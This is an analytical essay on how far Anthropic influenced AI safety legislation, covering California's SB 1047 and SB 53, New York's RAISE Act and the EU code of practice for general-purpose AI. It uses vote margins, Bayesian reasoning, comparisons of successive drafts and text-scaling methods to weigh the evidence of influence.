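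Bayes' rule can illustrate how much a developer's endorsement might change a legislator's view of a bill. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the bill is workable, and that the developer would endorse a workable bill 40% of the time and an unworkable one only 8% of the time. An endorsement is then five times as likely if the bill is workable, so it should raise her confidence to 83%. Opposition from a trade association is far less informative if she expects it to oppose almost everything. If it would oppose 80% of workable bills and 96% of unworkable ones, its opposition should lower her confidence only from 50% to 45%.

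Critics reply that the company may gain from the law. Rules can burden rivals more than the company that supports them, and a reputation for responsibility can attract customers and staff. If the legislator suspects this, she may think the developer would endorse an unworkable bill 32% of the time instead of 8%, and its endorsement should then raise her confidence only from 50% to 56%. If legislators believed David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture, Anthropic's support would thus lose most of its value, even if nobody showed that the law was bad.

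This reply has some merit in Anthropic's case. SB 1047 required a protocol broadly similar to a policy the company already had, so compliance would probably have cost it less than it would have cost a developer starting from nothing. Anthropic also assessed the bill favourably after lawmakers had adopted about half of its requests, so a legislator could reasonably conclude that the bill now suited Anthropic but not necessarily everyone. The company's reputation for caution made its support less surprising, and therefore a much weaker signal than an endorsement from the Chamber of Commerce would have been.

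Rivals with policies similar to Anthropic's criticised or opposed the bill, so its policy alone doesn't explain its position. Anthropic had also applied a protocol to a product, which lent weight to its judgement about whether developers could do so. Supporting regulation also exposed the company to political attacks, such as those Sacks later made. Its support was probably more informative than an ordinary lobbyist's briefing, though less informative than the cost of obeying the law would suggest.

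Even an informative signal matters only if it can change someone's decision. Legislators who already supported SB 1047 didn't need it, and those who rejected state regulation of AI on principle had no reason to care whether Anthropic could comply. The experiment on social lobbying suggests that legislators with the most distant views are the hardest to persuade. Any effect would have been mostly on members who were undecided and worried mainly about harm to the industry.

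### SB 1047's votes and veto

Anthropic's support is unlikely to have decided the vote on SB 1047. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate then approved the amended text by 29 to 9, according to the office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Both totals were eight more than the required majority, so Amodei's letter of 21 August would have been necessary only if at least nine supporters in one of the houses would have abandoned the bill without it.

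Amodei's letter about SB 1047 is unlikely to have changed the bill's odds of passage. It was addressed to the governor and stopped short of formal support. By the time he wrote it, the bill had also cleared its Assembly committees, the stage at which most unsuccessful bills fail. In Cohen and colleagues' sample, about 41% of bills failed in committee, while only about 3% cleared committee and then failed to reach the floor or lost the vote there.

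The July letter could have helped in another way, by contributing to amendments that kept wavering members from withdrawing their support. The Senate had passed the earlier version by 32 to 1. Despite the concessions to industry, the amended bill received three fewer votes in favor and eight more against. The campaign against the bill had grown over the summer, and the losses might have been heavier without the amendments. Even so, the bill could have lost eight more supporters in the Senate and still passed, and Anthropic was only one of several plausible sources of the amendments.

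Governor Newsom's decision was much less certain. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office summarised the message as claiming that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Wiener added that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the text.

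If Newsom meant what he wrote, Anthropic's support could hardly have satisfied him, because his complaint was that the bill covered the wrong models. Anthropic had requested changes to enforcement, liability and the new state office, none of which would have extended the bill to small models in risky settings.

However, governors can have reasons for a veto other than the ones they give. Business groups and members of Newsom's own party in Congress had urged him to reject the bill. Its supporters included academics and, according to Wiener's office, figures from Hollywood, women's groups and youth activists. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". She had just lost a long campaign, and she offered no evidence in her statement about what Newsom's office discussed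 with the companies. But the charge is plausible, and if it is right, the objections of larger developers outweighed one developer's qualified approval.

The letter's qualifications may also have mattered, because a governor could cite Amodei's favourable conclusion to justify signing the bill or his list of remaining problems to justify a veto. Unconditional support would have been more useful to the bill's backers, but it might have been less credible.

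The veto does not show that the letter had no effect. Suppose Newsom had a 40% chance of signing the bill without the letter, and someone considers it equally likely that the letter raised that chance by ten percentage points or did not change it. The chance of a veto was then 50% if the letter helped and 60% if it didn't, so learning of the veto lowers the probability of a ten-point effect only from 0.50 to 0.45. The veto is stronger evidence against a very large effect. If the choice were between no effect and a 40-point effect, the veto would lower the probability of the large effect from 0.50 to 0.25.

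### Measuring an endorsement with forecasts

A single bill can be more informative if people were forecasting its fate at the time. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the governor signs a bill and nothing otherwise. A price of 42 cents suggests traders put the chance at roughly 42%. An event study compares the price just before an announcement with the price just after. If the contract rises from 42 to 47 cents within an hour of a company's endorsement, traders apparently raised their estimate by about five percentage points in response to the news.

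The change in price will understate the effect if traders expected the endorsement. Let p₁ be the chance of enactment with the endorsement, p₀ the chance without it, and q the probability that traders had given to the company endorsing the bill. The price beforehand is q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀, and afterwards it is p₁. The change is therefore:

(1 − q) × (p₁ − p₀)

If an endorsement raises the odds of passage by ten percentage points, but traders already thought the endorsement 60% likely, the price will rise by only four points when it is announced. Anthropic had set out its conditions for supporting the bill in July 2024, and lawmakers published their amendments on 15 August. Traders who read both had some warning of Amodei's letter.

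The price can also rise when an endorsement has no effect on the bill's chances. Traders may suspect that the company has talked to the governor's office and wouldn't have backed a bill that was about to fail. They would then treat the endorsement as evidence of the governor's intentions. This is selection bias again, because the traders are responding to the company's choice of bill.

Other news makes it hard to isolate the effect of Amodei's letter to Newsom on SB 1047's odds. The day after he sent it, the Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto and lawmakers amended the bill on the floor. Any change in price between 20 and 23 August would combine the effects of all three events. Separating them would require hourly prices and a reliable record of when traders learned of each event. With SB 53, the endorsement came so close to the final votes that a rising price might reflect the bill's progress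 through the Legislature rather than the endorsement.

Markets on state legislation can also be thin, with few traders and little money at stake. If the best offer to buy a contract is 40 cents and the best offer to sell is 46, the last recorded price can jump by six cents when one trader buys after another has sold, even if nobody has changed their mind about the bill. A trader who wants the bill to look popular may also be able to push the price up cheaply. Forecasts from surveys or forecasting websites avoid some of these problems, but participants may not update them for days.

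Averaging over many endorsements would reduce the noise. Suppose the price typically moves three points a day for unrelated reasons, and a company's endorsement raises it by two. It would take about nine endorsements, each of a different bill and with no other major news at the time, to distinguish the effect from chance with reasonable confidence. A company that endorses one important bill a year would take about nine years to make that many.

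## SB 53: a late endorsement and an earlier idea

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 five days before the California Legislature passed it, too late to affect much of its text. But the law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic had published such a plan two years earlier. The company may therefore have influenced the law by setting an example that lawmakers copied, even if its dealings with them had little effect. Indirect influence of this kind can matter more than a letter or an endorsement, but it is harder to credit to one company because others have usually done similar things.

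### From the veto to the signature

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most advanced models. Fei-Fei Li, who had spoken against SB 1047, led the group with the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and published its final report on 17 June. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those disclosures, and that the government collect reports of incidents. The group called this approach "trust but verify" and did not endorse any bill.

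SB 53 began as a smaller proposal to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. In July, Wiener used the experts' findings to turn it into a broader safety bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The last two dates in the table come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

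| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The working group publishes its final report |
| 7 July | Anthropic publishes a proposal for transparency rules |
| 8 July | Wiener adds duties to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| 16 July | The Assembly's privacy committee adds a revenue threshold and, from 2030, yearly audits |
| 5 September | Amendments remove the audits and narrow the bill in other ways |
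| 8 September | Anthropic endorses the bill |
| 11 September | The privacy committee approves the amended bill, 12 to 1 |
| 13 September | The Senate gives final approval, 29 to 8 |
| 29 September | SB 53 becomes law |

### Who got what in the final amendments

The amendments of 5 September settled the final text. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing six days later, shows that the governor's office helped negotiate them. Wiener told the committee that he had worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also described negotiations with the administration. Neither said which changes Newsom's staff had asked for.

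Committee staff gave a different explanation. Their analysis for that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Both accounts could be right, since the governor's staff may have passed on requests from business. The outright opponents included the Consumer Technology Association, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further.

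The Chamber of Commerce coalition had sent detailed objections in July, which staff reproduced in the analysis for the earlier hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Comparing the objections with the September text shows that the coalition got much of what it wanted:

| Coalition's objection in July | Bill after 5 September |
|---|---|
| The Attorney General should not have unchecked power to redefine who is covered | The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature |
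| "Catastrophic risk" and "dangerous capability" overlap | One definition covers both |
| Developers should be able to rely on existing model documentation instead of a new transparency report | A developer can put the required information in its usual documentation |
| False statements should break the law only if intentional, or at least reckless | Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt |
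| Companies should have 60 days to correct a violation before paying a penalty | No such period |
| A developer should not be responsible for models that others have modified | No such exemption |

The coalition thanked Wiener for the improvements but kept its position. Anthropic, by contrast, said in its endorsement that it hoped California would build on the bill. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, and it worried that the computing threshold could miss some powerful models. The September amendments had just reduced the required detail and removed the Attorney General's power to update the definitions. Judging by their public statements, the coalition influenced these last changes more than Anthropic did. Anthropic may have asked for some of them in private, but its public position gives no reason to think so.

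Neither the July nor the September analysis lists OpenAI, Google or Meta by name as a supporter or opponent. At the September hearing the committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them. Their silence may have helped the bill more than Anthropic's support did, because all three had publicly criticised or opposed SB 1047 the year before. But they may have left it to their trade associations to oppose the bill, so their silence does not prove that they had dropped their objections.

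### What an endorsement on 8 September could change

The endorsement did not change the text, and none of Anthropic's three suggestions became law. California generally requires a bill to be in print for 72 hours before the final vote, which left Anthropic about two days to obtain an amendment. The Senate floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025) dates the Assembly amendments to 5 September, so the senators approved the version that Anthropic had endorsed.

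Legislators noticed the company's support. In July, staff illustrated the case for the bill with a letter from its sponsors and allied groups. In September they used only Anthropic's letter, which filled about a page of the analysis. The company's lobbyist also spoke in favour of the bill at the hearing. In the letter, Anthropic left out the three reservations and said only that no major bill was perfect. It was therefore a less ambivalent ally than in 2024, when Dario Amodei listed SB 1047's remaining problems for Newsom.

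KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* called the endorsement "a big win for Wiener" and noted that no other large AI company had backed the bill. Yet when Dixon asked about the large platforms, Wiener said that the trade associations had acknowledged his work on the bill, and did not mention that one leading developer had just testified in support. This is weak evidence that he did not consider the endorsement his best argument, although he may have used it more in private.

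The endorsement could have made little difference in the Legislature. The Senate passed the bill with eight votes to spare, and SB 1047 had passed there by the same margin without any developer's formal support.

The main uncertainty was whether Newsom would sign the bill, since he had vetoed the earlier one after a similar vote. A developer's support might reassure a governor worried about harming the industry, especially if trade associations were still objecting. But Newsom's staff had negotiated the amendments before Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the bill drew on a report he had commissioned. If his signature was already 90% likely for these reasons, the endorsement could have added at most ten percentage points.

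The prospect of an endorsement could have influenced the bill before Anthropic publicly announced its support. If Wiener knew in August which changes would win that support, he may have made some of them for that reason. Anthropic did not publish a list of conditions for SB 53 as it had for SB 1047, so outsiders have no requests to compare with the August negotiations. They can, however, compare the bill with the more general proposal that the company published in July.

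### The July proposal and the revenue threshold

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed that large developers follow a "secure development framework". It suggested exempting smaller companies, using possible thresholds such as about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. It presented both figures as ideas from internal discussions and invited start-ups to comment.

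On 7 July, SB 53 did not yet require developers to publish a safety plan, but by the next day it did. Nobody writes and clears such detailed legislation overnight, so Anthropic's published proposal cannot have been the source of that requirement. The working group's report, which had come out three weeks earlier, is a much better explanation. Anthropic could have shared its ideas with Wiener's staff before publishing them. It could also have known his amendments were coming and timed its proposal accordingly, in which case the bill influenced the proposal.

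Later versions provide better evidence. The table compares the July proposal with the text Wiener introduced the next day and the two sets of changes that followed. The 10²⁶ threshold refers to the number of calculations used to train a model.

| | Anthropic, 7 July | SB 53, 8 July | After the committee's July amendments | After 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Suggested cutoffs of $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations | Same, if revenue also exceeds $100 million | Same, if revenue also exceeds $500 million |
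| **Safety plan** | Secure development framework | Published protocol, described "in specific detail" | Same, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Published framework describing the developer's general approach |
| **Updating the scope** | Periodic review | Attorney General may redefine "large developer" | Same | Department of Technology makes recommendations |

The revenue threshold that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added in July is the clearest sign of Anthropic's direct influence on SB 53. Nine days after Anthropic published its proposal, the committee described the $100 million figure as one "recently referenced by Anthropic" and cited the proposal in a footnote. This is much stronger evidence than a match between two texts, because staff themselves identified the company as a source for the number.

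Staff presented the revenue threshold as a response to the working group's doubts about relying on computing power alone. But the working group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. Its report is therefore an unlikely source for the revenue threshold, which makes Anthropic's role more plausible.

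Even so, the committee might have added a similar test without Anthropic. Wiener had wanted to spare start-ups since SB 1047, which also had a $100 million threshold, though it applied to the cost of training a model. A staff member looking for a familiar number could have reused that one. Anthropic's proposal may have determined the figure, or reassured the committee that a leading developer considered it reasonable, but the idea may not have depended on it.

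About seven weeks later, in September, lawmakers raised the figure to $500 million for the main duties, although smaller developers of the most advanced models still had to publish basic information and report incidents. The final law kept a revenue test but not the number that staff had associated with Anthropic.

Anthropic later adopted SB 53's $500 million threshold. Its proposed federal framework, Anthropic (2026), would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. Someone who compared SB 53 with Anthropic's 2026 position would find the same $500 million figure in both and might conclude that the company had got its way, when it had changed its position to match the law. Preference attainment is therefore meaningful only if the preferences predate the decision.

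### The 15-day deadline

In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for 15 days to report a safety incident instead of SB 1047's 72 hours, but the bill kept the 72-hour deadline. In July 2025, Wiener's expanded SB 53 set a 15-day deadline, which remained in the final law.

On its face, this looks like delayed influence, where a request that failed in one bill succeeded in the next. The order of events fits, and Senator Wiener wrote both bills. He had a reason to revisit objections to SB 1047 when he drafted its successor, and Anthropic's letter would have been an obvious place to look for them.

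The 15-day deadline did not come from New York, whose legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 with a 72-hour deadline. The working group's recommendations on incident reporting, as California staff quote them, include no deadline. The Chamber of Commerce coalition commented on the deadline only after it was in the bill, and asked for flexibility because a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. The later text lets developers amend their reports but keeps the deadline.

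However, 15 days was already a common deadline elsewhere. The EU's AI Act, which became final shortly before Anthropic wrote its 2024 letter, generally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident. American drug companies have 15 days to report serious and unexpected side effects. Both precedents were available to the drafters of SB 53. Committee staff listed the AI Act among the bill's inspirations, and the working group had modelled its advice on adverse event reporting in other industries. Anthropic may have taken its 15-day figure from the same sources.

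How much the match shows depends on how likely the drafters were to choose 15 days on their own. Suppose they would almost certainly have chosen it if they were following Anthropic's letter, and had a one-in-three chance of choosing it otherwise, because they would also have considered periods such as seven, ten or 30 days. The match is then about three times as likely if they were following the letter, so someone who had put the chance of that at 25% should raise it to about 50%. If Anthropic had asked for 17 days and SB 53 had said 17 days, the match would be close to conclusive.

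In July, committee staff asked whether 15 days was too slow, given New York's 72-hour deadline, and Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring developers to report an imminent danger to life to the authorities within 24 hours. Anthropic's preferred 15-day deadline therefore applies to most incidents, but for the most urgent ones SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 was.

Nothing on the public record shows who proposed the 15 days, so the link to Anthropic's letter is plausible but unproven.

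Other requests Anthropic made in 2024 also fared better in SB 53 than in SB 1047. Anthropic had wanted to remove contractors from SB 1047's whistleblower rules and drop the customer checks for cloud providers. SB 53 has no such checks, and the September amendments removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. The Chamber of Commerce coalition had also objected to counting contractors as employees, but it had suggested a new term covering both groups, so the amendment was closer to Anthropic's old request than to the coalition's recent one.

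That still isn't strong evidence of influence. SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, so a company that asked for a dozen deletions in 2024 would have gotten most of them even if Wiener had never read its letter.

### How company practice became a legal duty

The central duty in SB 53, to publish a safety framework and follow it, has a longer history than any of these details. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promised stronger safeguards for models that reached them. The nonprofit now called METR, which tests AI models, also worked on this approach and published its own account that month. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had promised the White House that they would test their models before release and report publicly on their limitations.

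OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. They may have been following Anthropic's example. But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, which gave all of them a reason to write one.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The British and South Korean governments had organised the commitments, and some of the signatories, such as Meta, did not yet have a framework. By then, governments and much of the industry backed the idea, as Anthropic did.

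Senator Scott Wiener and his allies acknowledged that they were building on these promises. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" and named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made them. The July text of the bill included a finding that developers had already committed to creating safety protocols. Anthropic described the requirements as practices that it and many other developers already followed. These statements are good evidence that company practice influenced the law, but they don't show that the law depended on Anthropic's practice in particular.

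The working group also drew on other developers. In the passages that California staff quoted to explain the July amendments, the group cited a Google document about a Gemini model that had set off an early warning for cyberattacks and an OpenAI document about models close to a "high risk threshold" for biological threats. Staff used both as reasons to make developers disclose their capability thresholds. Thresholds that trigger safeguards are the most recognisable feature of Anthropic's 2023 policy, but the committee took its examples from two rivals and described such thresholds as "ubiquitous". If Anthropic's policy influenced this part of the bill, it probably did so by influencing Google and OpenAI first.

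The group's other arguments had little to do with AI companies. It argued for mandatory disclosure by pointing to the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about the dangers of smoking, and for outside checks by pointing to the energy industry's private forecasts of environmental harm. Cuéllar, one of the group's leaders, later accepted a job as chief global affairs officer at Anthropic. That is a reason to ask about his contacts with the company while he worked on the report, but it is not evidence that the company influenced it, and he shared the leadership with two others.

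Lawmakers had more models for the duty to publish. SB 1047, which Wiener introduced before the Seoul summit, had already required a published protocol. The EU's AI Act makes developers document how they manage serious risks and disclose this to officials, though not to the public. The sponsors of SB 53 told the committee that some of the required contents mirrored the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that grades developers on what they disclose. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told NBC that the need for more transparency was among "the AI policy ideas with the most consensus behind it", according to *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025).

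Anthropic's credit shrinks quickly over a long chain of influence. The route to SB 53 can be divided into four links: from Anthropic's policy to its rivals' policies, from those to the Seoul commitments, from Seoul to the working group, and from the working group to SB 53. If each link had an 80% chance of depending on the one before, the chance that the whole chain depended on Anthropic would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 60% per link, it would be about 13%.

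This calculation leaves out routes that skip some of the links. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments and could comment on the working group's draft, and Wiener said in 2024 that he had modelled SB 1047 on developers' practices. Anthropic's overall role could therefore be larger than the product of the links. The idea's other sources are already a reason to use low figures for the individual links.

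It is also unclear whether adopting a safety policy counts as advocacy. Anthropic had reasons to adopt one even if no legislature copied it, such as managing its own risks and reassuring customers. Lawmakers could have copied the policy even if Anthropic had stayed silent about SB 53, so the policy's effect should not be added to the endorsement's.

The strongest case for the 2023 policy's influence may be that it affected timing. Governments and other companies were already moving towards written safety plans, so some version of the idea would probably have reached California eventually. An early working example could have brought it there sooner, or made a requirement to publish such plans seem more practical to Wiener in early 2024, when few developers had anything comparable.

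Because SB 53 lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, company practice can continue to influence what the law means. In December 2025, Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Other developers and state officials could treat that plan as a benchmark, though the law does not require anyone to match it.

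### New York's version

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If other states copy a provision that exists because of Anthropic, the company might deserve some credit for the copies too. New York is the obvious state to check, but lawmakers there passed the RAISE Act before SB 53 contained any rules on safety plans.

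At first, New York influenced California. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added audits to SB 53 in July 2025, staff cited New York's RAISE Act as a sign that audits could be important. The New York bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, while the maximum under SB 53 as enacted is $1 million.

New York then borrowed from California in turn. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. The revised law uses California's $500 million revenue threshold and similar rules for published frameworks, but keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

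New York thus took a revenue test from California, which Anthropic may have helped to introduce, at a level from the September negotiations. It did not copy the provision that most closely matches Anthropic's 2024 letter. Before SB 53 passed, lawmakers had replaced the $100 million figure that California staff had attributed to the company, so New York did not copy that either. New York's own bill already included the duty to publish a safety plan.

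Credit for a copied provision also depends on whether the second state would have adopted it anyway. Hochul and the companies lobbying her could have arrived at a revenue test without SB 53, since sparing smaller developers was a popular aim in New York too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that SB 53 would have lacked a revenue test without Anthropic, and a 60% chance that New York would have lacked one without SB 53. The chance that New York's test depended on Anthropic is then 30%.

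## The EU code of practice: one voice among hundreds of contributors

Anthropic's part in the EU code of practice is much harder to trace than its dealings with California, where anyone can compare a letter and a dated proposal with the bills. More than a thousand people contributed to the code, and AI developers also met the drafters separately.

### What the code does

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Their providers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

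According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. The Act's duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers began a year later.

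The European Commission maintains that the code adds nothing to the Act's obligations. If so, a company that influenced the code changed what officials accept as compliance rather than the law itself, but that can matter just as much to a developer.

### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, called for participants in July 2024. Nearly 1,000 joined the first online meeting on 30 September, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Yoshua Bengio, who had publicly supported SB 1047, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

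The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants could comment during meetings or in writing afterwards. The final version was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July. By then the process had involved over 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) shows how hard it is to connect a submission with a change. The experts drafting the code had received 427 submissions to an opening consultation and 354 responses to a survey on the first draft. In their opening statement, they wrote that this feedback had led to substantial changes, but they did not attribute any change to a particular participant. They also warned that they might not yet have got to the provisions that had stayed the same. An unchanged provision in an early draft is therefore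 poor evidence that they had rejected a request to change it.

### The charge of privileged access

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The Commission said this was because providers were the "main addressees" of the code.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that this arrangement had helped large technology companies weaken the drafts. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, 15 American companies made up nearly half the reported list for the provider workshops, to which about 350 other organisations had no access. In the working groups, these organisations submitted questions through an online platform where others could vote for the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants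 could not unmute themselves. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled that officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and claimed that all participants had used the same channels, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of workshops for providers only. A better defence is that the companies building the models know most about which tests are feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the process could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

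Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but a participant who can only vote on questions has much less opportunity to persuade a chair than one who can talk to her.

Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reports that the campaigners also objected to the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting, and planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. One of the firms, Wavestone, had a contract to help deploy Microsoft's AI assistant in French companies. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. Summaries can affect which requests reach the drafters, though the campaigners gave no example of a consultant distorting a summary.

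A more serious charge was that, in the final months, a few leading American companies received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz, a retired Commission official, and Oueslati, a policy researcher, made this claim in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). They did not name the companies, so their article does not establish whether Anthropic was one of them.

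The provider workshops are little help in separating one developer's influence from another's, because just over 30 companies had the same access, if 15 were nearly half of the total.

### What is public about Anthropic's input

Corporate Europe Observatory names Anthropic among the companies invited to the provider workshops. It quotes lobby papers from Google, Microsoft and Meta, but none from Anthropic. Sources told the group that the Commission had not distributed the workshop minutes, despite committing to do so. Anthropic's statement about the code doesn't mention any changes it had requested so, unlike for SB 1047, there is no list of requests from which to calculate preference attainment.

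Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign the code, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025). Its stated reasons were that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that flexible standards could keep up with the technology. It also claimed that the safety frameworks the code required "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

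This is a claim of influence by example, like the one about SB 53. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) offers it some support, because the experts suggested rules of the form "if a model has this capability, these safeguards must be in place", which is how Anthropic's policy works. But Anthropic's rivals had similar policies by then, and the experts credited industry practice in general, along with the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct from the G7 governments.

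The list of risks is a better test of Anthropic's influence. While the code was being drafted, Anthropic's policy set formal thresholds for two dangerous capabilities: helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and automating AI research. The first draft of the code listed both as systemic risks. The final code kept the weapons risk but dropped automated research as a separate risk. It also covered cyberattacks and manipulation, for which Anthropic had set no formal thresholds. Drafters working mainly from Anthropic's policy would probably have produced a different list.

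### Three provisions from the first draft to the last

The table compares the first draft with the final safety and security chapter on three provisions.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 | Whom the change favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that signatories must always assess | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, automated AI research, large-scale discrimination | The first four | Developers |
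| External testing before release | "Sufficient" independent testing, as appropriate | Required, unless the model is as safe as a comparable one or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators | Both developers and safety groups, in part |
| Publishing safety frameworks and reports | Publication, with sensitive details removed | Summaries only, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Developers that prefer confidentiality |

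The best-documented lobbying on this chapter concerned discrimination. In papers sent to EU governments, Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change. Such a specific match is fairly good evidence of influence.

The experts could also have had a legal reason. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. Members of the European Parliament rejected this kind of reading in a letter reported by ANSA (2025), accusing the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what legislators had agreed. If they were right, the Act did not require the change, and lobbying is a more likely explanation. Anthropic benefited as well, since it had one less risk to assess, but there is no public sign that it asked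 for the change.

The changes to external testing are easier to explain without lobbying. In the first draft, the experts asked how the code should allow for the "current immaturity of the industry" that evaluates models. An exception for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator addresses that problem. A nonprofit representative quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory said companies resisted external evaluation, but far less than they resisted the copyright rules. Safety groups still got a firmer requirement than the first draft's.

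Anthropic's preferences are clearest on the publication provision. In 2024 it asked California to make developers publish redacted safety protocols, and three days before the final code appeared it proposed something similar for American law. The first draft of the code was closer to that position than the final text was. Either Anthropic failed to persuade the experts, or it didn't press the point, or it took a different position in private. If its private position was different, its public statements are no guide to what it wanted from the rest of the code.

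### Comparing texts by computer

Comparing drafts by hand works for three provisions and a few companies, but researchers have turned to software for hundreds of contributors. *Interest group influence on EU policy-making* (Klüver, 2009) compared interest groups' positions with the Commission's legislative proposals on 15 issues, using Wordfish, a program that estimates each document's position from how often it uses each word. Klüver planned to extend the analysis to 59 issues.

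Wordfish assumes that the expected number of times a document uses a word, λ, follows this formula:

log λ = α + ψ + β·θ

Here α adjusts for the document's length, ψ adjusts for how common the word is, θ is the document's position, and β measures how strongly the word separates one side from the other. Suppose "burden" has a β of 0.8, a company's submission has a position of 1, and a rights group's has a position of −1. If the two submissions are equally long, the company should use the word about five times as often, because e^(0.8 × 2) is 4.95. The program estimates the positions from thousands of such counts. The groups closest to the final policy then count as the winners.

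In a case study, Wordfish's results correlated highly with hand coding of the same documents. But the method measures preference attainment (whether a group got what it wanted), not influence, and it can miss what a group wants on a particular provision. Wordfish ignores word order, so it may barely distinguish "the code should require external testing" from "the code should not require external testing", which differ by one word. It also places each document on a single scale, so a company that wants strict rules on weapons and loose ones on copyright may look moderate.

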